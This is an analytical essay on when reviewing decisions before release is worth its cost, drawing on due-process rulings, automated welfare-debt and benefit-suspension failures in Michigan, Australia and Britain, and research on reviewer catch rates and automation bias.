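
u = 1 − X/H.

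Whether a later correction undoes the harm depends on how soon the harm occurs and how long the correction takes. It also depends on whether anyone can return what the person lost and, if not, how well money can make up for it.

Suppose an agency wrongly stops a benefit of $100 a week that a family should have received for another 40 weeks. Without the money, the family pays $30 a week in interest and late fees. After eight weeks it loses its flat, which costs another $3,000. If nobody corrects the error, the total harm is $4,000 in lost benefits, $1,200 in interest and fees, and $3,000 for the flat, or $8,200.

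| Correction | Harm that remains | Recoverable share |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks, with back pay | $120 | 99% |
| After 10 weeks, with back pay | $3,300 | 60% |
| After 10 weeks, without back pay | $4,300 | 48% |

In the first two rows, the agency repays every dollar it withheld. The six extra weeks still cost the family $3,180, nearly all of it because the eviction falls between the two dates. An average delay can therefore be misleading, since the harm depends on how many corrections arrive before the rent is due.

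### From a blocked card to a lost flat

When a bank blocks a card payment as possible fraud, it may text the customer to ask whether the payment is genuine. The customer replies, tries again and pays a minute later. Unless the delay loses the customer the purchase, for example because someone else buys the last ticket, u is close to 1, so the bank can tolerate many false alarms.

When a platform deletes a post by mistake and restores it a week later, the lasting harm can be almost nothing or a great deal. A guide to mending bicycles loses a week of readers out of perhaps several years, while a post about a concert that Saturday is worthless by the time it is restored. The error, the delay and the correction are the same in both cases, so the platform cannot work out u from its own procedures without knowing what the post was for.

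Wages lost to a delay are easier to replace. *What the law requires before release and afterwards* covers two people, Smith and Wilson, who started work six weeks and one week late, respectively, because of errors in their background checks. Money can make up for a late start, but a successful dispute only corrects the report. To recover the lost wages, the applicant must either persuade someone to pay or go to court.

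A landlord who turns an applicant down may let the flat to someone else within days, while a consumer reporting agency has 30 days to investigate a dispute. Once the flat is let, correcting the report does not make it available again. The correction may help with the next application, because the same false match can recur, but for the lost flat u is about zero unless somebody compensates the applicant. With u at zero, the loss per error in the break-even rule is H + d·K, where d is the correction chance and K the cost of a correction, so a higher correction chance does not reduce the harm.

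### Why welfare needed a hearing first

American courts have had to decide whether back pay makes up for an agency wrongly stopping someone's benefits. They decide these cases under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 US Supreme Court case, New York City residents challenged how officials ended their welfare payments. The city already checked these decisions before stopping payments. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should end. The recipient then received a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing, appear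 in person and question witnesses only after payments had stopped. Recipients who won at the hearing were repaid all the withheld money.

The Court held that the hearing had to come before benefits ended. Welfare pays for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so ending it can take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits". Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, added that someone who has to find food and shelter is less able to fight the decision. In the break-even rule, waiting without benefits lowers both the correction chance and the recoverable share.

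New York's rules promised a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12. Even on that schedule, people would have gone more than four weeks without income, and counsel conceded that officials did not meet the deadlines.

The required hearing could be less formal than a trial, but the recipient needed notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to confront adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that a government unable to stop payments quickly would investigate more before starting them, so some eligible people would wait longer for their first payment. A check before termination can thus shift some of the waiting to new applicants, and the break-even rule would have to include their longer wait among the drawbacks of review.

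### Why disability benefits did not

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court reached the opposite result for Social Security disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968. According to the opinion, as reproduced on the legal information site FindLaw, a state agency sent him a questionnaire in March 1972, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then told him it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the agency confirmed its decision, and federal officials accepted it and ended his benefits that July.

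The Court upheld the procedure, and courts still use its test to decide how much process the government owes someone. They weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure wrongly deprives someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that more safeguards would require.

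This is close to the break-even rule in *When a check before release is worth its cost*. The first factor covers the harm that back pay would not undo, the second covers the error rate and the catch rate, and the third covers the cost of review. However, the Court wrote that cost alone could not settle the matter.

On the first factor, the Court noted that someone who won a later hearing would receive full back pay, so the only loss was the interruption of income, as in *Goldberg*. But disability benefits are not limited to the poor. Some recipients have savings, a working spouse or a private pension, and those who fall below the subsistence level can apply for welfare. The Court acknowledged that the hardship could still be significant, since recipients waited more than a year after their benefits ended for a decision following a hearing.

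On the second factor, the Court thought a hearing would add less in disability cases than in welfare cases. Welfare decisions may depend on whether officials believe a witness, but disability decisions usually depend on medical reports, which doctors can explain in writing. The Court allowed the oral hearing to come later because Eldridge had received written notice and could see the evidence and answer it before his payments stopped. The ruling therefore does not support an agency that cuts people off without warning and relies on back pay alone.

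The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Hearings had overturned 58.6 percent of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed, but the government cited an overall reversal rate of only 3.3 percent. That figure left out reversals at reconsideration, the first step of an appeal, which made up about three-quarters of all reversals. With them included, officials reversed 12.2 percent of all denials, according to a footnote in the opinion. Reconsideration took a median of two months.

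Excluding quick reversals makes sense for estimating how many people wait a year for a correction, but not for measuring how often the agency was wrong. If the 58.6 and 3.3 percent refer to the same reversals, only about 5.6 percent of denials reached a hearing. Neither rate measures how many uncontested denials were wrong. The Court treated the rates as relevant but not decisive for a different reason, which was that people could submit new evidence at any stage. Between 30 and 40 percent of appealed cases involved a new medical examination, so a reversal might reflect new evidence, as with health insurance appeals.

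### What happens while a person waits

Brennan noted in his *Mathews* dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on the family's home and sellers repossessed their furniture, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would have replaced the monthly payments but would not have returned the house.

The majority was concerned with cases in general, and many people can manage a gap in income. Full back pay with interest may repair nearly all the harm to someone with savings. But people who cannot manage the gap lose more from the same error and are less able to contest it, and an average across all cases hides this difference.

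Suppose half the people whom an agency wrongly cuts off have savings. An uncorrected error causes each of them $1,000 of harm, and they have an 80 percent chance of a correction, which undoes 90 percent of the harm. An uncorrected error causes each person without savings $5,000 of harm, and they have a 20 percent chance of a correction, which undoes 30 percent. On average, later correction undoes $720 of harm for each person with savings and $300 for each person without, or 17 percent of the total harm. Multiplying the average chance of correction (50 percent) by the average share of harm undone (60 percent) would overstate this as 30 percent.

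Three governments have since learned how hard it is to repair a large number of benefit decisions at once.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared information from claimants and employers and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. Claimants received a questionnaire, often in an online account they no longer used, and had ten days to answer. If they did not answer, the software could issue a finding of fraud.

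Until August 2015, it could do this without any staff member reviewing the case. Nobody had to consider whether the claimant had meant to deceive the agency or had made a mistake. A finding of fraud could carry a penalty of four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the agency could collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and withdrew the accusation of fraud in 93 percent of them. That error rate applies only to the fraud findings, because some of those claimants may still have been overpaid. In a second group of findings, where staff had played some part, the error rate was still about 44 percent. The two rates may differ partly because staff 

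saw different kinds of cases.

Michigan refunded about $21 million, but the refunds did not cover bankruptcies or the interest that people had paid on other debts. For years the state argued that it could not be made to pay damages. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue for violations of their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, seven years after the fully automatic findings ended.

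### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Beach (2026) describes its rule in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. If the person could not explain the difference, the government declared a debt.

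In an invented example of this error, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, correctly reports this and receives a benefit. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300, averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid A$100 a fortnight and owes A$1,300, when she owes nothing.

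This fault was predictable. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later royal commission notes that people who do not work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings, especially students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. Before Robodebt, officials had used the same kind of data only to select about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year for a compliance officer to review. Robodebt dropped that review and left recipients to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

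The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In one sense, the error rate was 100 percent, because the government has conceded that it had no legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. Some of these people may still have been overpaid, and the settlement has a separate category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had collected. The figures do not show how many of the original debts were wrong in amount.

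Beach notes that the government continued to use income averaging even though tribunals rejected it in numerous individual cases. A person who appealed could get rid of a debt, but the department went on sending others debts calculated the same way. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and lasted almost three more years.

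The government decided in 2020 to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. The class action also sought damages for economic loss and for stress, anxiety and stigma, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The 2021 settlement of A$112 million, if split equally among the people who had repaid money, would have given each of them less than A$300.

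Documents that the royal commission made public led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. Most people who repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who can document their losses may receive more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years for full compensation.

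Some people cannot be fully compensated. The settlement includes relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt had materially contributed. Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused. The scheme also did not save the government money. Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost of the scheme at more than A$2.4 billion.

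### Britain's travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most recipients must live in the United Kingdom, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. To find them, HMRC obtained travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. If the records indicated that a claimant had been out of the country for at least 12 weeks, HMRC suspended the payments and gave the claimant a month to prove residence.

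The records came mainly from information airlines collect before departure, so they could include people who had booked a flight and never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others flew out and came back by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and returned by road across the Irish border.

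HMRC knew the data had gaps, so in a 2024 pilot experienced staff checked payroll records and excluded claimants who were still employed in Britain before suspending anyone. HMRC dropped that check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. A minister described the check as "inadvertently omitted" in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. Another answer in November, published by UK Parliament (2025), attributed the omission to a wish to "streamline the process".

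*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending auditor, gives a fuller explanation. Staff decided at a workshop in May 2025 to move the check to the end of the process. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were unavailable, and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. Nobody formally assessed how this would affect claimants. The Home Office's search had also grown from the previous 12 months of travel to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

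| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible by enquiry | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet settled in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Suspended claimants later cleared | 39% | 59% |

If HMRC had run the missing check, even in the simplified form it later introduced, 5,327 families would have kept their payments. But 8,829 of the remaining 18,467 suspensions, or 48 percent, would still have been wrong. The true error rate may be somewhat lower, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably made it easier to pass the eligibility check.

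HMRC began to repair the damage within two to four weeks of noticing it, far faster than Michigan or Australia. It had settled 76 percent of the eligible claims by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. A family with two children whose payments stopped in mid-September and resumed in mid-November would have gone without roughly £400 at 2026 rates. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, so u was probably high if the family had savings.

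There is little evidence on how the wait affected other families. HMRC could not calculate how long people had waited on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each, and it cited this and the low number of complaints as signs of how claimants had fared. But people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and fewer than 4 in 1,000 of those it had cleared did so. As with credit report disputes, a low number of successful claims can mean that there was little harm or that few people pursued a claim.

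The scheme did find thousands of ineligible claimants, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Most of that saving did not require immediate suspension. Paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for another four weeks would have cost about £1.6 million, assuming each had two children, which is less than 3 percent of the saving. In March 2026 HMRC restarted the scheme with the payroll check restored and a month's notice before any suspension.

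### Many separate mistakes or one faulty rule

A clerk who mistypes a name and a scanner that misreads a date make *independent errors*, meaning that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Income averaging made *systematic errors*, meaning that the same fault produced a wrong result for everyone with a similar pattern of earnings. Two systems can have the same error rate over several years but need very different controls, because systematic errors occur together rather than at the fairly steady pace of independent ones.

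Suppose a complaints desk can correct 500 errors a week. One system makes an average of 400 independent errors a week, and everyone affected complains. The weekly number will normally vary by about 20, the square root of 400, so the desk will almost never fall behind. A second system makes no errors for five years, until a faulty rule produces 104,000 in a single week. Both systems make about the same number of errors over the five years, but the desk needs 208 weeks to clear the second system's complaints, and the average person waits two years for a correction.

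If these were the families in the earlier example, who lose their flats after eight weeks, the desk would reach only the first 4,000 in time. The other 100,000 would get their back pay after being evicted. The recoverable share therefore falls as the queue grows, even for the same benefit or job. A calculation that uses the share from an ordinary week will overstate how much harm correction can undo after a systematic error.

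In Britain, HMRC handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week of 15 September 2025 and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. Open cases also rose, but calls per open case roughly quadrupled. In Australia, Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes a department that tried to cope with demand by hiring short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise. For certain periods, its letters to recipients did not include a telephone number. A surge in demand can therefore lower the chance of correction as well as lengthen the wait.

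Systematic errors are easier to correct later in one respect, because an operator that identifies the fault can find everyone affected and correct all the cases without waiting for complaints. HMRC restored 5,327 payments after running the payroll check on its open cases, and Australia eventually cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. Correcting cases together lowers the cost of each correction and also helps people who would never have complained.

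The operator has to recognise the pattern first, and complaint totals may not show it. HMRC's total count of child benefit complaints did not rise in autumn 2025, although more than 14,000 eligible families, only about 1 in 500 of those receiving the benefit, had lost their payments. Officials can also miss the pattern in individual appeals if they treat each successful one as an isolated mistake.

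*System Errors and Due Process*, an essay on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, discusses *Herring v. United States* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court had to judge the significance of a single error. Police had arrested a man because a database still listed a warrant that officials had withdrawn months earlier. The majority let his conviction stand, partly because it did not consider the mistake systematic. The essay questions how the justices could be sure of that. One wrong entry cannot show how many others the database contains.

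The essay also cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued soon after *Goldberg* that agencies should adopt quality assurance because hearings alone would not make their decisions accurate. A hearing can establish whether one student owes A$1,300, but checking whether averaging is a sound way to calculate debts requires looking at many cases together, preferably before the agency sends the letters.

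That doesn't have to take many reviews. If a rule is wrong in 20 percent of cases, a random sample of 20 has only about a 1 percent chance of containing no error. An operator that holds back the remaining decisions until it has checked the sample can prevent thousands of errors with 20 reviews. If errors are instead independent and occur in 0.5 percent of cases, the same sample would contain one only about a tenth of the time, and finding it would help only one person.

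HMRC's pilot covered far more than 20 cases, but it included the payroll check and used a shorter search period, so its error rate did not apply to the rollout. Its results were also a warning, because 39 percent of the people suspended were eligible. HMRC focused on the other 61 percent, a rate that compared well with its other investigations, and expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden.

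A sample can also miss a fault that affects a small group. About 800 of the 23,794 people in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland, where the land border made the travel records especially unreliable. A random sample of 20 people would have included none of them about half the time.

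## How many errors a review before release catches

If reviewers catch 60 percent of wrong reports, as assumed in the hiring example, each review of a negative report is worth $30.78. If they catch fewer than about one in ten, the $5 review costs more than it is worth. Critics of review before release mostly object to its cost, and supporters mostly reply that errors cost more, but both assume that reviewers find the errors.

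### A randomised test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best test of this assumption comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a US federal body that decides disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly for disability. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions for full-time staff attorneys to check before release. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft.

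Drafts were sent to the attorneys at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been equally good before review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases. If review removed errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims should have reversed or sent back fewer of them. The programme had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed decisions or sent them back.

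The sample was large enough to detect a modest benefit. Suppose veterans appeal 10% of all decisions, and 30,000 of the 600,000 decisions went through review. The appeal rates for reviewed and unreviewed decisions would then differ by more than about 0.35 percentage points by chance only one time in twenty. A review that prevented a tenth of the appeals would have lowered the rate by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%.

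Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, reported in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article on the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's site, that the court reversed or returned three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had pronounced free of error. As with health insurance appeals, that share cannot be applied to decisions that nobody appealed. A second comparison avoids this problem because it uses decisions that both the attorneys and the court reviewed. The attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. If the court was right each time, the attorneys caught at most about 17 percent of errors of this kind.

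The Board thinks the court is sometimes wrong. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concern an inadequate explanation of the decision, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony by Congress's auditors. Board officials told GAO that no statute defines an adequate explanation, which gives the court wide discretion. They also said that many cases come back through an agreement between the parties, without a judge examining them. A returned case therefore doesn't prove that the Board wrongly refused a benefit, though it does make the veteran wait longer.

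The researchers think the programme failed because of its design. The Board also used the programme's results for the "accuracy rate" of 91 to 95 percent that it reported to Congress, and every error the attorneys recorded would have lowered that figure. David Ames, a co-author who had run the review office, said in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that talented attorneys had spent their time on "an essentially arbitrary number".

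Much of this design was still in place when GAO examined it. Reviewers looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and most of the team and its chief had to agree on an error before the judge received a memorandum about it. The judge could ignore the memorandum, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors before the decisions went out.

The catch rate in the break-even rule should therefore include only the errors that someone corrects, not every error that reviewers detect. If reviewers detect 17 percent of errors and judges act on half of the memoranda, the review stops about 8 percent, which is too few to justify $5 a case in the hiring example.

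Reviews also miss errors because they cover only a sample of drafts. In the 2022 fiscal year, the Board issued 23,529 decisions under its newer appeals procedure. Reviewers sampled 1,779 of the drafts and found errors in 144. Correcting all 144 would have removed less than 8 percent of the errors, even by the Board's own lenient definition. Limited coverage can't explain the result of the experiment, because the experiment compared only drafts that received a review with drafts that did not.

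The experiment would also have missed any benefit from using the attorneys' findings to train all judges better, because both groups of decisions would have improved together. There is little sign of a large improvement, however. The court returned, in whole or in part, over 80 percent of the appealed decisions in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an analysis by the law firm CCK Law that includes data for 2025, still puts the share at about 80 percent.

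### Why rare errors are hard to see

A reviewer at the Board who looked closely would have found errors every week, while a reviewer at a screening company may go for days without seeing any. Experiments suggest that the rarity of errors alone makes reviewers miss a larger share of them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who seldom found a tool gave up searching sooner, although the tools were no harder to see. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

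Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could take back an answer, and suggested that perhaps people had got used to pressing the "no" key. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also let volunteers take back answers, but used more realistic pictures, and their volunteers still missed many of the rare targets.

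Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast clinic, where few images show cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers there, compared with 12 percent when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

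All of these tasks involve searching pictures. Comparing a name with a court file is simpler, so the miss rates do not carry over directly. Reviewers probably stop early for the same reason, though. Someone who has approved 300 reports in a row without finding a mistake has learned, correctly, that the next one is almost certainly fine.

The low-prevalence effect weakens the case for checking every report more than the case for checking only the reports that could hurt someone. The comparison so far assumed the same catch rate for both. In the hiring case, a reviewer who checks 100 negative reports a day sees five wrong ones, while a reviewer who checks 100 reports of every kind sees one wrong negative report every four days. If the first reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors and the second catches 40 percent, full review is worth $1.03 per report instead of $1.54, and it still costs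 $5.

### Agreeing with the machine

A reviewer of automated outputs usually sees the system's answer before forming an opinion. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept such an answer instead of checking it independently. A reviewer can miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation even though the evidence against it is on the screen.

Many laws nevertheless rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if the decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Green concludes from research on how people work with algorithms that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies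 may also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty system easier to adopt, and junior staff then take the blame for its errors.

Rather than leave decisions to the machine, Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and win public approval before starting. This standard is demanding, but the second requirement is easy to apply to a screening company, which could be asked what share of errors its reviewers catch.

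The research applies less to false matches than to some of the decisions Green discusses. A reviewer can often tell from a court file whether a conviction belongs to an applicant, but a judge who sees a defendant's risk score has to decide how much to trust a prediction, because no file can show whether the defendant will commit a crime next year.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations. When simulated AI systems favoured candidates of a particular race, participants went along with that preference up to 90 percent of the time. When they had no recommendation, or a neutral one, they chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. But the candidates were similarly qualified, so no single choice was a factual mistake. People may defer less when the record in front of them plainly contradicts the recommendation.

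Extra work can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Requiring some of them to correct every suggestion they marked as wrong made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A screening company gives its reviewers the same reason to approve records if it requires a written justification only when they remove one.

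Replacing the human reviewer with a second program avoids boredom, but the program's findings can also go unused. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31 percent of the runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent noticed and fixed a mistake, so it can't give a catch rate. It does show that an error can remain even after a check has found a problem.

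### When approval is only a signature

Some reviews are too quick to involve any checking. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors refused the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

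Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple tool for paying doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. That is a better answer to a charge of delayed treatment than to one of wrong bills. The 1.2-second figure also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, since software can compare codes accurately without a doctor. But if the comparison was accurate, the accuracy came from the software, and the doctors' approval added almost nothing.

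Officers reviewing Baltimore's speed camera tickets missed errors even when the evidence was easy to read. A police officer approved each ticket before it went out. In 2012 the *Baltimore Sun* described a driver whose ticket gave his speed as 38 miles an hour, although the photographs and a three-second video showed his car stopped at a red light. At that speed it would have travelled about 50 metres during the clip. A later audit put the error rate for the city's 2012 tickets at around 10 percent, though officials had claimed it was below 1 percent. The audit doesn't show what share of wrong tickets the officers caught, because that also depends on how many they rejected, but many clearly got past them.

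Such a signature looks harmless under the break-even rule because it costs so little. At $100 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs about three cents. In the hiring case, a check that cheap would pay for itself if it caught just one error in 1,500.

The rule misses the effect of the signature on everyone else. Suppose employers act on 40 percent of wrong negative reports when they know that nobody has checked them, and on a larger share, a′, when they believe that a person has. Each negative report then leads to an average of a·e wrong rejections without review and a′·e·(1 − s) with it. Review reduces the number only if

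s > 1 − a/a′.

If the promise of review raises the share from 40 to 45 percent, reviewers have to catch more than 11 percent of the errors before applicants are better off. If reviewers catch almost none, the review increases the number of wrong rejections. Rejected applicants may also be less willing to dispute a report that someone has supposedly checked, which would lower the chance that an error is corrected. This is a version of Green's objection that includes the catch rate a review needs to overcome it.

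### Reading a whole report or checking one detail

These cases don't show that review has to fail. The Board's attorneys had to judge legal reasoning under a forgiving standard, and Cigna's doctors had hardly any time. A screening company can give its reviewers a much narrower question.

Reading a background report is a poor way to find a false match, because the records in it may be accurate but belong to someone else. The New Jersey man's report, which listed another man's charges, could look consistent. To find the error, a reviewer needs a fact from outside the report, such as the middle name on the court file, and an instruction to compare it with the applicant's.

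Britain's child benefit scheme gives a rough measure of how many errors one such comparison can catch. HMRC's payroll check only required staff to look up whether a claimant flagged by travel records was still employed in Britain, using records unrelated to travel. If everyone the check cleared was eligible, it caught 38 percent of the eligible claimants who had been wrongly flagged in the first rollout, and 27 percent in the pilot.

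The catch rate of a narrow check depends on how often the data it compares are available. Suppose every false match shares the applicant's first name, surname and date of birth, and one in ten also shares the middle initial. Comparing initials would catch 90 percent of false matches if court records and employers always provided one. If only 60 percent of court records include a middle name, the rate falls to 54 percent. If employers also provide the initial for only half of their applicants, it falls to 27 percent. Requiring employers to provide it for every applicant would then double the catch rate and add $13.85 to the value of each review, without adding to the reviewer's work.

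The comparison also needs a clear answer. The Volokh Conspiracy cites research in which people comparing high-quality passport photographs made errors half the time, although matching two faces looks like a narrow task. Dates of birth are easier to compare, since two people can agree on whether 12 May and 21 May are the same. But a reviewer still has to decide whether a difference is real or a clerk's typing mistake, and a strict matching rule will remove some accurate records.

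The Social Security Administration has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error and flags them for the adjudicator before release, according to The Regulatory Review. Adjudicators don't have to search for these errors themselves, but the tool may encourage them to stop looking for other kinds.

### What raises the catch rate

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight in which catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The cases above fit the framework well, although it is not an experiment. Cigna's doctors could not have detected much in a second, and the Board's attorneys had no power to make a judge change anything.

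Catching errors most obviously requires time. A judge at the Board has to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, or about one every hour and a half, and a typical file runs to thousands of pages. One judge told Ho and Marcus about having to sign decisions that he or she would have refused to sign in earlier years. Reviewers face the same pressure. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report on federal agencies, recommends that agencies treat review as a separate duty with protected time, because production targets at the Social Security Administration had crowded it out. In 2013 that agency capped its judges' output at 960 decisions a year. Most of the evidence on workload comes from surveys and interviews, so it is hard to say how many more errors an extra ten minutes would catch.

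Reviewers also need evidence beyond what the system used. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, warns that if the automated system, the second reviewer and the auditor all misread a policy in the same way, the check fails without anyone noticing. A similar failure is possible in background screening, where First Advantage's review team reports a record when two identifiers match. If these are the name and date of birth that produced the hit, the team will wrongly report the record of a stranger who shares both. Hiding the software's verdict until the reviewer has compared the details would help reduce automation bias but could not make up for missing evidence.

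People can lack independence too. Ho and colleagues write that insiders may have to criticise colleagues or superiors, while outsiders can judge more freely but know less about the work. They also advise agencies to sample more heavily from the kinds of case where they expect errors, since a purely random sample wastes effort on kinds that are nearly always decided correctly.

Planting known errors among the real ones makes errors less rare for reviewers and measures how many they catch. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. Suppose a screening company mixes five false matches of its own into every 100 negative reports. The reviewer would see about ten errors a day instead of five, and the extra work would cost 25 cents per real report. If this raises the catch rate from 60 to 65 percent, it is worth $2.57 per report. After 200 planted errors,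 the company would also know its reviewers' catch rate to within about seven percentage points. That estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. The company must also make sure that no planted error reaches an employer.

Finally, someone has to act on what the reviewer finds. A company can hold a report until the reviewer approves it, or release it on schedule unless the reviewer objects in time. The second is faster, but reports go out unreviewed in busy weeks. A reviewer who can stop a report can abuse that power or use it badly, so the company should also count the accurate records that reviewers remove. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggests combining peer review, random samples and targeted review, and periodically testing whether the system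 achieves its goals. The Board ran its programme for years before outside researchers carried out that test.

### What a lower catch rate costs

The table shows the hiring case at different catch rates, with every other value unchanged. The third column gives the smallest share of negative reports that must be wrong for a $5 review to pay for itself. The last column gives the largest share of accurate negative records that reviewers can remove by mistake before the review loses money.

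| Catch rate | Value per negative report | Lowest error rate | Most false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $30.78 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 38% | $19.49 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 17% | $8.72 | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | $5.13 | 4.9% | 0.01% |

Targeted review is worthwhile by a wide margin even at a catch rate as low as the British payroll check's. At 17 percent, the highest rate the Board's attorneys could have achieved on defective reasoning, it is worthwhile only if reviewers almost never remove an accurate record.

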